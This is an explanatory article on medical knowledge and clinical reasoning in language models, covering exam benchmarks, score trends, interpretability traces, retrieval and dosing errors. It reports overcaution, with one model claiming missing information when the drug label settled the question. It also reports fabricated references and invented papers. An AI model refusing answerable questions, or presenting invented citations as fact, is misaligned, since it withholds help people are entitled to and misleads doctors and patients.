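# Medical knowledge and clinical reasoning in language models: how they answer, explain and err with confidence

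## What a language model is asked to do in medicine

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learned from text that included medical writing. Students now ask them exam questions, patients describe symptoms to them, doctors ask them for second opinions, and developers are building versions that carry out tasks in patients' records. These uses require a model to recall medical facts and apply them to a particular person, and a model can be able to do one but not the other.

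A 71-year-old man arrives at a small hospital after two hours of chest pain that spreads through to his back. His electrocardiogram shows the pattern of a heart attack, and the hospital has no way to open a blocked artery with a catheter. He has never had a stroke or a serious bleed. His blood pressure is 168/94 in the right arm and 122/70 in the left. A doctor could ask a model whether it is safe to give a clot-dissolving drug to someone with a suspected tear in the wall of the aorta. It is not, as the doctor could confirm in any textbook, and that answer doesn't depend on this man's case. The doctor could also ask whether this man should get the drug now. The electrocardiogram favours giving it, but his back pain and the difference in blood pressure between his arms suggest a torn aorta. A tear can itself block a coronary artery and produce the same electrocardiogram, and in that case the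 drug could kill him. The sensible course is to scan his aorta first.

Knowledge recall means producing a medical fact that is true for every patient, such as the rule about clot-dissolving drugs. Clinical reasoning means combining a patient's findings with medical facts, under uncertainty, to reach a diagnosis or decision, such as whether to treat this man or scan him. Medical educators have never agreed on a definition of clinical reasoning. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) treat this lack of agreement as an established finding and use their own definition, which also requires the reasoner to revise the assessment as new information arrives and to justify the plan.

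The difference matters for safety because a misapplied fact is harder for the reader to catch than a wrong one. A doctor who suspects that a model has a drug rule wrong can look the rule up. But suppose the model recommends the clot-dissolving drug and explains that the electrocardiogram shows the pattern of a heart attack, that the pain began only two hours ago, that early treatment saves heart muscle and that the man has no history of stroke. All of these statements are true, so checking them would not reveal the mistake, which lies in what the explanation leaves out.

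The boundary between recall and reasoning is open to dispute. An emergency physician who has seen many torn aortas may recognise this one from the unequal arms before weighing the evidence, and much expert diagnosis relies on this sort of pattern recognition. A model whose training text contained hundreds of similar cases could do the same. The boundary also depends on the definitions used. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), which sorts medical tests for AI by the ability they measure, counts applying established information as knowledge and reserves "reasoning" for interpreting evidence and context to reach a judgement. It seems best to use the two terms to describe what a task demands of whoever answers it, since the same case can require reasoning from a student and little more than memory from a specialist.

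### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these predictions. Any medical facts the model can produce without looking them up are stored in those weights, as part of what researchers call its parametric knowledge. This procedure doesn't require the model to consult a source, and it produces fluent wrong answers in the same way as right ones.

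A chain of thought is the reasoning steps that a model writes before or with its answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what follows, so the steps can change the answer. At first, users had to ask for these steps. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer, usually by reinforcement learning (a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward). Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, cite OpenAI's o1 series as exemplifying this change and note that the intermediate steps can be wrong.

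On exam questions, turning reasoning on improves scores a lot, but increasing it further adds little. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested Kimi K2.5 with and without reasoning. It answered 94.5% of the questions correctly with reasoning and 85.0% without, at about fifty times the price. Raising the reasoning effort of three other models from low to high changed their scores by between −0.9 and +1.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

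### Four uses, and what counts as an error in each

An exam question gives the whole case, a short list of options and one answer that the examiners consider correct. Any other choice counts as an error, however well argued.

A patient's open question comes without multiple-choice options and often lacks the facts needed to answer it. Someone who asks about a headache may not mention that it came on within a second, or that she is pregnant. A model can err by saying something false, reassuring the patient too early or failing to say when to call an ambulance. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a good answer as one that recognises when more context is needed, explains uncertainty without overstating confidence and helps people understand when to seek care. Failures are most dangerous in urgent situations. In test conversations about such situations, OpenAI found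 that the error rate fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, to 0.4% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 a year later.

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. The model may work from a long record, and the reader can check the result, although only trials with real users can show how well that check works. Errors include advice that is wrong for the patient, claims that the record contradicts, and omissions. Omission now looks like the larger problem, since the best models seldom contradict the record but often leave out something that belonged in the answer. In a test on long patient records, listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the highest accuracy score is 98.9%, from GPT-6.2 Sol, while the highest completeness score is 64.8%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

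Some systems act without a clinician in between. An agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps, can order a test, change a prescription or write the note itself, and entering a sound decision wrongly may harm the patient as much as making a bad one. PhysicianBench measures this kind of work with 100 cases in a simulated record system. The cases contain 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent must pass every checkpoint in a case to complete it. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran 22 models on it. The ten that led its overall ranking failed about 14% of the checkpoints but half of the cases, because a case has nearly seven checkpoints on average. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.1, completed 62 cases. The ten models typically failed 17.4% of the checkpoints for carrying out an action and 12.8% of those for clinical reasoning.

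### The tests and their scoring

Most published scores come from a few public question sets, which *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes and compares. MedQA uses questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Each has a vignette (a short written patient case), a question about diagnosis or treatment, and four options. The test portion contains 1,273 questions. MedMCQA uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which test single facts from 21 subjects. In PubMedQA, the model must answer a published study's research question with "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on the study's abstract, so it tests careful reading as much as medical knowledge. MedXpertQA, released in 2025 as a harder replacement, adds questions from specialist board exams and has up to ten options per question.

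All fourteen models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison did better on MedQA's patient cases than on MedMCQA's single facts. These scores do not fit well with treating MedQA as a test of reasoning and MedMCQA as a test of recall. *MedPRMBench* (2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that American-style vignettes are common in the text models learn from, while MedMCQA covers a wider range of material, including the basic sciences. If so, some of what looks like reasoning on MedQA is recall of similar cases.

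Scoring by option letter takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it. But the options also help the model. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them and put the same questions to twelve models, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of the fall probably comes from questions that have several defensible answers without the options, because the grader accepted only the answer in the key. The rest suggests that models gain a lot from eliminating options and recognising the right one, whereas a doctor has to come up with the diagnosis without a list to choose from.

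Free-text answers need a different method. Physicians can read and grade them, and such grading revealed the weaknesses of Flan-PaLM, a 2022 Google model, while it led every multiple-choice test in its suite. But physicians are slow and expensive, so test makers now have them write the marking scheme and have a model do the marking. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. According to *Introducing HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 conversations and draws on 262 physicians in 60 countries. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, including negative points for harmful content. A rubric for the man with chest pain might give ten points for advising a scan before the drug, give three for noticing the difference between his arms, and deduct ten for recommending the drug at once. An answer that noticed the difference but still recommended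 the drug at once would score below zero.

The weight given to each criterion matters a great deal. Jiang and colleagues report an experiment by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that physicians had marked as critical for safety. A plain average of the criteria would have hidden this gap. The experiment had only five scenarios, all deliberately difficult, so the exact figures will not carry over to ordinary questions.

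A model used as a grader can misjudge answers, and its reliability depends heavily on who writes the criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites one comparison in which model graders were about 27% more accurate with expert criteria than with model-written ones, and another in which rubrics written by the grading model inflated the scores. HealthBench avoids the second problem by having physicians write the criteria, though this takes a lot of their time. It uses a single model, GPT-4.1, as the grader, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that HealthBench's makers afterwards checked the model's verdicts against physicians'.

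### Scores from 2022 to late 2026

MedQA has the longest record. The scores below for Codex, GPT-4, Med-PaLM 2 and the human groups come from Nananukul and Kejriwal. The scores for 2026 come from tests that Freyer and colleagues ran in October.

| Year | Model or group | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| | Human passing mark | 60.0% |
| | Human experts | 87.0% |
| 2022 | Codex (OpenAI) | 60.2% |
| 2022 | Med-PaLM (Google) | about 67% |
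| 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.1% |
| 2023 | Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 86.5% |
| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 95.1% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 96.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 96.9% |

MedQA scores are now too high to rank the leading models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by one question out of 1,273, and the margins of error of all three 2026 models overlap. Only questions that some models get right and others get wrong can separate them, and few of those remain. The twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal compared all answered the same 668 questions correctly, more than half of the test.

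Questions that every model misses are no more useful, and many of them look faulty. There were 107 across MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and a smaller set of board-preparation cases. On 94 of them, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same "wrong" answer. One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient manages daily activities, is *alone* an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The answer key has "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers used to audit the keys, judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician has ruled on these questions, but a model that scored higher on them might only be agreeing with a bad key.

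Models may also have memorized the questions, since all of these sets have been on the internet for years. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from the answer options alone. Across the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on questions that a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others, so familiarity seems to help somewhat but does not account for most of the score.

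HealthBench became less useful for comparing models faster than MedQA did. In 2025 its scores still varied widely, with OpenAI reporting 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3. The InclusionMed Collaboration tried HealthBench for the first release of its index in autumn 2026 but left it out because eight models, ranging from flagships to small ones, scored too close together (a standard deviation of 4 points or less). It also rejected three tests of medical knowledge because at least three models had reached 85 out of 100 on each. The index includes HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations built on clinicians' own queries, with scores adjusted for answer length. The ten leading models still have room to improve on this test, with median scores of 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculations.

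Models with similar scores on medical exam questions can differ greatly on other medical tasks. In Freyer and colleagues' tests at high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Luna scored 95.2% on MedQA and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.6%. On the InclusionMed agent tests, which cover work in patient records, research computing and hospital administration, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 42.6 and GPT-6 Luna averaged 24.7. Jiang and colleagues cite Alaa and colleagues, who found that a leading model's success on exam questions only weakly predicted its success on real clinical cases, and that the ranking of models could reverse between the two. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), extra medical training raised several small models' MedQA scores, but those models did worse than their untuned originals on a set of clinical tasks that included choosing a procedure and filling in a missing medication.

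## How a model stores and recalls medical facts

A language model learns medical facts during training by predicting the next token in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the training program changes each weight very slightly, in the direction that would have made the correct token more likely. Suppose the text reads "doctors often begin treatment of type 2 diabetes with" and the next word is "metformin". The adjustment makes "metformin" a little more likely to follow that phrase, and also similar phrases, because the same weights take part in many predictions. After training on thousands of sentences that mention metformin near diabetes, blood sugar and kidney disease, the model can answer questions about the drug even when their wording did not appear in training. The association is spread across many weights, each of which also serves other facts, so there is no entry for metformin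 that a developer could look up and correct.

How well a model learns an association depends heavily on how often its training text repeats it. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how often abbreviations from clinical notes appeared together with their meanings in large collections of training text, then compared those counts with how accurately models expanded the abbreviations. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.72, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn a term. But public text poorly reflects what doctors write. American notes use AVSS for "afebrile, vital signs stable", but the two never appeared together in two of the collections, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the abbreviation wrong.

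### From findings to an unstated diagnosis

A model turns each token in a prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention carries information between positions in the text, so the model's computation at "blood pressure" can reflect the word "pregnant" two lines earlier. Another operation processes the information that has reached each position and adds associated information. The last layer gives the probability of each possible next token.

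*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. A single unit inside a model usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore built a substitute for parts of the model out of "features", units that mostly respond to one recognisable concept each, such as pregnancy or liver disease. They could then map which features raised or lowered the activity of others for a given prompt.

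One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about. It answered visual disturbances, and protein in the urine was another likely answer. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, but features for it became active inside the model. Pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure, while the other findings contributed little. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, a reasonable alternative, also became active. The pre-eclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the condition, which led to the answer.

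A map of this kind is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in Claude itself. This switched off the features for visual problems and other signs of pre-eclampsia, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease. The original answer therefore depended on the unstated diagnosis.

One traced example can show that a model is capable of this, but not how often it happens. This was a textbook case with a clear leading diagnosis. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. Their substitute model also reproduces the original imperfectly and takes the attention step as given, so part of the computation remains unexplained.

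A trace also does not always show whether a model recalled an answer or reasoned its way to it. In another case, a 45-year-old man had worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model picked chest pain as the symptom to ask about. This was a good choice because chest pain helps distinguish a blocked coronary artery from heart failure. But the researchers could not tell from the trace whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis. Heart attacks may have come up only because they are dangerous and common in text about the heart. Even the pre-eclampsia answer could come from joining two well-learned associations, one from the findings to the disease and one from the disease to its other symptoms.

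### From disease to symptoms, and back

Those two associations run in opposite directions, and a model does not learn them equally from medical text. A textbook chapter usually starts with a disease and lists its symptoms, while a patient's record starts with symptoms and gives a diagnosis later, if at all. Going from symptoms to disease is harder because most symptoms have many causes, and the most likely cause depends on how common each disease is as well as how well it fits the symptoms. A rare tumour may cause headaches in nearly everyone who has it and still be a very unlikely explanation for a headache.

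Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?*, tested what each kind of text contributes by further training several copies of each of two small models on the same number of tokens. For each model, one copy received textbook-style material, such as definitions, explanations and questions about single facts. Another received patient cases, drawn from exam questions and from hospital records that the researchers had cut off at successive points in the patient's stay. The remaining copies received mixtures of the two. The results below are for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

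| Test | Before | Textbook-style training | Patient-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, basic-science questions | 50.2 | 55.7 | 55.4 |
| MedMCQA, single facts | 55.8 | 68.6 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA, patient cases | 59.6 | 67.2 | 71.6 |
| Hospital records: main diagnosis | 72 | 76 | 83 |
| Hospital records: discharge disposition | 15 | 26 | 52 |
| Disease to symptoms | 53.2 | 64.7 | 57.7 |
| Typical symptoms to disease | 26.8 | 30.2 | 35.1 |

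The two kinds of training did about equally well on knowledge questions, but patient cases helped far more on hospital records. The widest gap was in predicting discharge disposition, which is where the patient goes after leaving hospital, such as home or a nursing facility. The last two rows cover only diseases that appeared in both sets of training material, and each kind of text did better in its own direction. Fan and colleagues see a gap between knowing and doing, in which a model learns facts from textbooks but not how to apply them.

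The hospital results probably exaggerate that gap. The researchers built the test and part of the patient-case training data from the same hospital database in the same way, so only the case-trained copy had practised this type of task. On Medbullets, a set of exam-style cases that neither copy had trained on in the experiment, the scores were 46.1% after textbook-style training and 46.8% after patient cases. Missing knowledge still caused about 70% of wrong answers after either kind of training. These models are also very small, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The leading models have learned from much more text of both kinds, so these gaps will not be the same size in them. Asking a model for a fact and then for a decision that depends on it would test the gap more directly.

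### How recall fails

Rare diseases are a weak point because few documents mention them. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) measured how often a model's first diagnosis was correct for diseases of differing rarity. Eight small open models were right about 40% of the time on the less rare diseases and at most 5% of the time on the rarest. Medical training helped little, since the best of five specialised models reached 7.6% on the rarest diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reached 18.6%. Reasoning also helps little when a model has barely learned that a disease exists. Turning it on raised DeepSeek's score to 22.4%, but part of that gain came from differences in which cases received an answer. On the cases that both settings completed, the gain was 1.9 points.

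The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the relevant findings, so missing details in the prompt do not explain these failures. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) tested models on single medical facts with no patient case, and they correctly judged only 41% of those about signs and symptoms. The researchers traced the errors mainly to uncommon terms such as "swallow syncope" (fainting brought on by swallowing), and checked how rare the terms were by searching PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

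A model can also recall medical recommendations that are out of date. When a medical society revises a guideline, the old version remains in the training text, along with years of articles that cite it. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built 721 questions from pairs of older and newer guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time. Most of its wrong recommendations were outdated ones, with the superseded answer chosen 15.1% of the time and another wrong answer 2.9%.

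Guan and colleagues found that models' accuracy declined gradually as guidelines got newer, even among guidelines published before the models' training text ended. They suggest that a recent guideline appears in fewer documents than one that has been cited for a decade. If so, repetition would affect recall of guidelines as it does recall of abbreviations and rare diseases. The models were also poor at linking recommendations to dates. When asked what a guideline had recommended in an earlier year, they scored only a quarter to a half as well as they did on current recommendations. This matters when someone uses a model to judge whether a doctor's past decision was reasonable at the time.

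In cancer care, one outdated fact can lead to further errors in a model's advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that uses old criteria can assign the wrong stage to a tumour, which then changes the treatment plan. A model may also cite evidence for a superseded treatment that was valid under the earlier standard. A doctor who looks up that evidence will find that it is real and supports the treatment, and may see no reason to check whether newer evidence has replaced it.

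Doses are easy to mix up because one drug has several correct numbers. A label for paracetamol (acetaminophen) gives the amount in each tablet, the maximum single dose, the hours to wait between doses and the daily maximum. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It had checked the total against the daily limit of 4,000 mg but ignored the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. The researchers asked eight models 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, and the models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the rules prohibited. GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of them, approved 14.9%. It answered only 54.8% of all questions correctly, while answering "no" every time would have scored 49.6%. Many of its errors came from excessive caution, as it often replied that information was missing when the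 label settled the question.

Drug doses for patients with failing kidneys have to be calculated. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked the free versions of six chatbots for antibiotic doses in three such cases in the summer of 2025. Agreement with the researchers' reading of the literature averaged 63%, ranging from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, an assistant built for clinicians. Some disagreement is understandable because the evidence is thin and experts give ranges. Inconsistent answers to the same prompt are harder to excuse. When one user entered the same prompt three times, ChatGPT's recommended daily dose varied by 469% on average, where 100% means one answer was double another.

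In one answer, Claude recommended a bad dose for a 10 kg child on continuous dialysis after doing some of the work correctly. It correctly calculated how fast the machine would clear fluid and applied standard equations to a published model of the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing where the figure came from, although the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg. It also reported the dose as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour, ten times what its own figures implied. A hurried reader who saw the equations could easily have assumed that the dose followed from them.

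A model can also invent a fact, and Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group, which lets the model answer. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated the familiar-name features, although the model could not reliably recall his papers. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. A question about an obscure trial of a well-known drug could plausibly go wrong in the same way, and training that rewards guessing would make the problem worse.

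Invented references are the easiest of these errors to count, because anyone can check whether a paper exists. Three tests published in 2026 show that the rate varies widely. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions from orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were fabricated and fewer than half were correct in every detail. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested surgical information from nine AI models. Five invented no references, while 34% of those from Grok 3 were false. Some of the false references had plausible titles and made-up web addresses at institutions such as the Mayo Clinic. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every chatbot except OpenEvidence returned references that did not exist. The researchers thought OpenEvidence might be searching collections of medical papers instead of writing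 references from memory.

### Looking facts up instead

Retrieval means searching documents when the question arrives and giving the model the passages found. A developer first chooses the documents, such as guidelines and journal articles, and splits them into short passages. A separate program turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the user's question, then compares the question's vector *q* with each passage's vector *p*, usually by cosine similarity:

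*similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)*

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. When a guideline changes, the developer can replace the document without retraining the model. Some newer systems let the model write its own searches and run several before it answers.

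Each stage can fail, and scoring only the final answer doesn't show which one did. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts judge every stage for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the American licensing exam. The system found 16 passages per question and passed them to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model.

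The search was the weakest stage. Only 22% of the passages supported any part of the correct answer, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered a third of the statements an answer needed. For exam-style cases, 15% of passages were relevant, compared with 28% for patients' questions. A long case contains many details, such as an old operation or a normal test result, that can lead the search to the wrong subject.

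The models then chose poorly from the passages they received. Each question had about 3.5 relevant passages on average, of which GPT-4o cited 1.8 and Llama 1.2. Both cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. They also added references that were not among the passages, and 77% of Llama's additions were impossible to verify, compared with 13% of GPT-4o's.

Retrieval made the final answers slightly worse. It lowered the share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error by 6 points, from 68%, and led Llama to leave out more of the necessary statements. Both models were less accurate when they cited irrelevant passages, especially Llama. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%.

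Kim and colleagues then tried to improve retrieval by training a filter to remove irrelevant passages and using the model's first answer as a new search query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA, and GPT-4o's by up to 3.4 and 6.6. They did not help GPT-4o on MedQA, where it already scored 92% without retrieval. Retrieval therefore seems to help mainly when the model doesn't already know the answer.

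Newer models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, have also had mixed results with more flexible search tools. Guan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on their guideline questions without tools and with two different sets of research tools. In this part of the study, it scored 79.7% on current recommendations without tools, 85.3% with one set and 76.6% with the other. In one failure they examined, the search found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

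### When a passage and a stored belief disagree

A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training, and neither source is always more reliable. The passage may be a new guideline that corrects an outdated belief, or a bad study that the model should not rely on.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested the second situation with absurd evidence. They took reports of real clinical trials and replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. They then asked nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the "treatment" worked. The models mostly accepted the reported results, though they more often called the effect uncertain when they weren't given the reports. In its reasoning, one model suggested that a SIM card "might imply a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material. Instructions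 to be sceptical helped only a little. The test is somewhat unfair, since the models were asked what the given studies showed and a faithful summary of a nonsensical study is itself nonsensical, but a doctor would still have objected to a trial of mustard gas.

Medical training may help with less extreme conflicts, but the evidence is mixed. *HealthContradict* (2025) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1-8B was better than the original at using correct documents and resisting incorrect ones. The medically trained model that Mo and colleagues tested was no more suspicious of absurd treatments than the other models.

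Models can also fail in the opposite way, by reading a correction but not fully applying it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. They gave each model the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, so it did not have to search for them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 14 models, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully included only 77.9% of them in its advice. The researchers sorted errors by type only for Qwen3-4B, a small model. Its common errors included omitting a condition, such as which patients qualify, and making a recommendation stronger or weaker than it was in the guideline.

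An incomplete update can be harmless, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations were clinically correct, but about one in twelve were wrong even though the prompt contained the relevant evidence. A GPT-5 grader produced these figures, and two clinicians who reviewed 300 answers found a similar pattern. They judged 144 of the answers incomplete, and 61 of those 144 clinically wrong. Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority. This reduced the share of answers that repeated outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the model fully included about the same share of the changes. Outdated knowledge stored in the model therefore seems to explain only a small part of the problem.

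Supplying the right facts can even introduce new errors. When Kousar and colleagues added the drug labels to their dosing questions, all eight models became more accurate, with GPT-5.6 Terra rising from 54.8% to 67.0%. But six of the eight became worse at noticing that a question lacked necessary information, such as the time of the last dose, and GPT-5.6 Terra approved the same number of prohibited doses as before. The labels corrected some of the models' mistakes about the drugs, but the models still had to compare the rules with what the person had taken and notice what the person had left out.

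Retrieval works well for facts that are rare, new or in need of a source the reader can check, provided the search finds the right passage. It helps less with applying facts. For the man with chest pain, a search on clot-dissolving drugs would probably return the warning about a suspected tear in the aorta, but the model would still have to identify his back pain and unequal blood pressures as reasons to suspect one.

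## How knowledge and reasoning are measured separately

A model that recommends the clot-dissolving drug for the man with chest pain may not have learned that the drug is dangerous when the aorta is torn, or it may have learned this but failed to connect it with his back pain and unequal blood pressures. Both failures produce the same wrong answer, so scoring only the final answer can't distinguish them.

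Researchers have tried to separate knowledge from reasoning in several ways. An expert can read the model's written reasoning, or a program can sort exam questions by whether they demand knowledge or reasoning. Researchers can also score each step of a chain of thought, or test the model on a fact alone and then on a case that depends on it. Researchers define "reasoning" differently across these methods, and some of the best-known numbers depend on choices that have little to do with reasoning.

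### Expert reading of written reasoning

The simplest method is to ask a doctor what went wrong. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, began this work in 2022 with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They gave it MedQA questions and told it to think step by step. A medical expert on the team then read 50 of its chains of thought and looked for three skills: understanding the question, recalling facts not given in the question, and taking nontrivial reasoning steps. For each skill, the expert noted whether the text contained at least one success and whether it contained at least one failure, so one chain of thought could receive both marks.

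| The chain of thought contained at least one | 16 right answers | 34 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning step | 15 | 20 |
| Incorrect reasoning step | 2 | 29 |
| Correctly recalled fact | 14 | 22 |
| Incorrect or missing fact | 4 | 25 |
| Correct reading of the question | 16 | 29 |
| Misreading of the question | 1 | 17 |

Reasoning errors were the most common fault in the wrong answers, but they usually occurred alongside knowledge errors. Of the 34 wrong answers, 29 contained a reasoning error and 25 contained a knowledge error, so at least 20 contained both. Only four to nine contained a reasoning error without a knowledge error, and these are the clearest cases of a model misusing facts it had. Even among the 16 right answers, four rested on text with incorrect or missing facts.

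In just under half of the wrong answers, the model never narrowed the options down to one. It still had to give a letter, and Liévin and colleagues found that it favoured some letters over others. These failures are hard to classify as errors of knowledge or of reasoning because, like a doctor who cannot decide between two diagnoses, the model may lack a fact or may not have weighed the facts available.

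This method can show that a chain of thought contains an error, but not that the error caused the wrong answer. When both kinds of error are present, either could have caused it. Longer chains are also more likely to contain at least one success and at least one failure. Only one expert did the marking, so we can't tell how often a second would have agreed. The written steps also may not have produced the answer. Writing them out made almost no difference to InstructGPT's accuracy on MedQA, which was 46.0% when it answered directly and 46.1% on average when it wrote out its steps first.

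### Sorting the questions

Expert reading is also slow and must be repeated for every new model. Sorting the questions by what they test requires human judgement only once. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowledge-heavy question as one that a single recalled fact can answer. A reasoning-heavy question requires several steps, such as combining findings or interpreting them to reach a diagnosis. A model that does well on the first kind but badly on the second would seem to know medicine without being able to apply it.

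To sort thousands of questions, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that assigns each text to a category. They started with PubMedBERT, a small language model trained on medical papers, and trained it further on questions from MedXpertQA, whose makers had labelled each question as a test of reasoning or of understanding. On 100 questions held back from training, half of each kind, the classifier agreed with the original labels 81% of the time.

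The classifier's 81% accuracy is about as good as people's. Medically trained annotators agreed with the labels 79% of the time, and two of them disagreed with each other on 18 of the 100 questions. But a much simpler program that used only the number of words in each question reached 72%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so length alone was enough to gain 22 of the classifier's 31 points above chance. Reasoning questions in the training set averaged 115 words, and knowledge questions averaged 64.

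Some of the classifier's mistakes suggest that it relies on length too. One question gives the age, medical history, vital signs and blood results of a woman with signs of diabetes, then asks which screening test for kidney damage she should have. An expert labelled it as knowledge, since the choice of test hardly depends on those details, but the classifier labelled it as reasoning. It made the opposite mistake on a short question about how a baseball pitcher's upper arm would move during a throw.

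Thapa and colleagues then sorted 12,609 questions from eleven test sets and found that only 32.8% were reasoning-heavy. This figure depends on which tests they included. The share was 65.4% for MedQA and 8.5% for MedMCQA, which supplied a third of the questions. Without MedMCQA, the overall share would be 44.9%. The scheme also doesn't fit PubMedQA well, because the classifier put 95.8% of its questions in the knowledge category even though they partly test careful reading. The finding still suggests that a high average across popular medical tests may reflect recall more than reasoning.

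All the models scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, scored 56.9% on knowledge and 44.8% on reasoning. The table gives the scores of three larger general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. Its last two columns leave out MedXpertQA. They are approximate because they are recalculated from the scores Thapa and colleagues list for each test.

| Model | Knowledge, all tests | Reasoning, all tests | Knowledge, without MedXpertQA | Reasoning, without MedXpertQA |
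|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0 | 68.9 | 81 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 79 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 58.5 | 77 | 81 |

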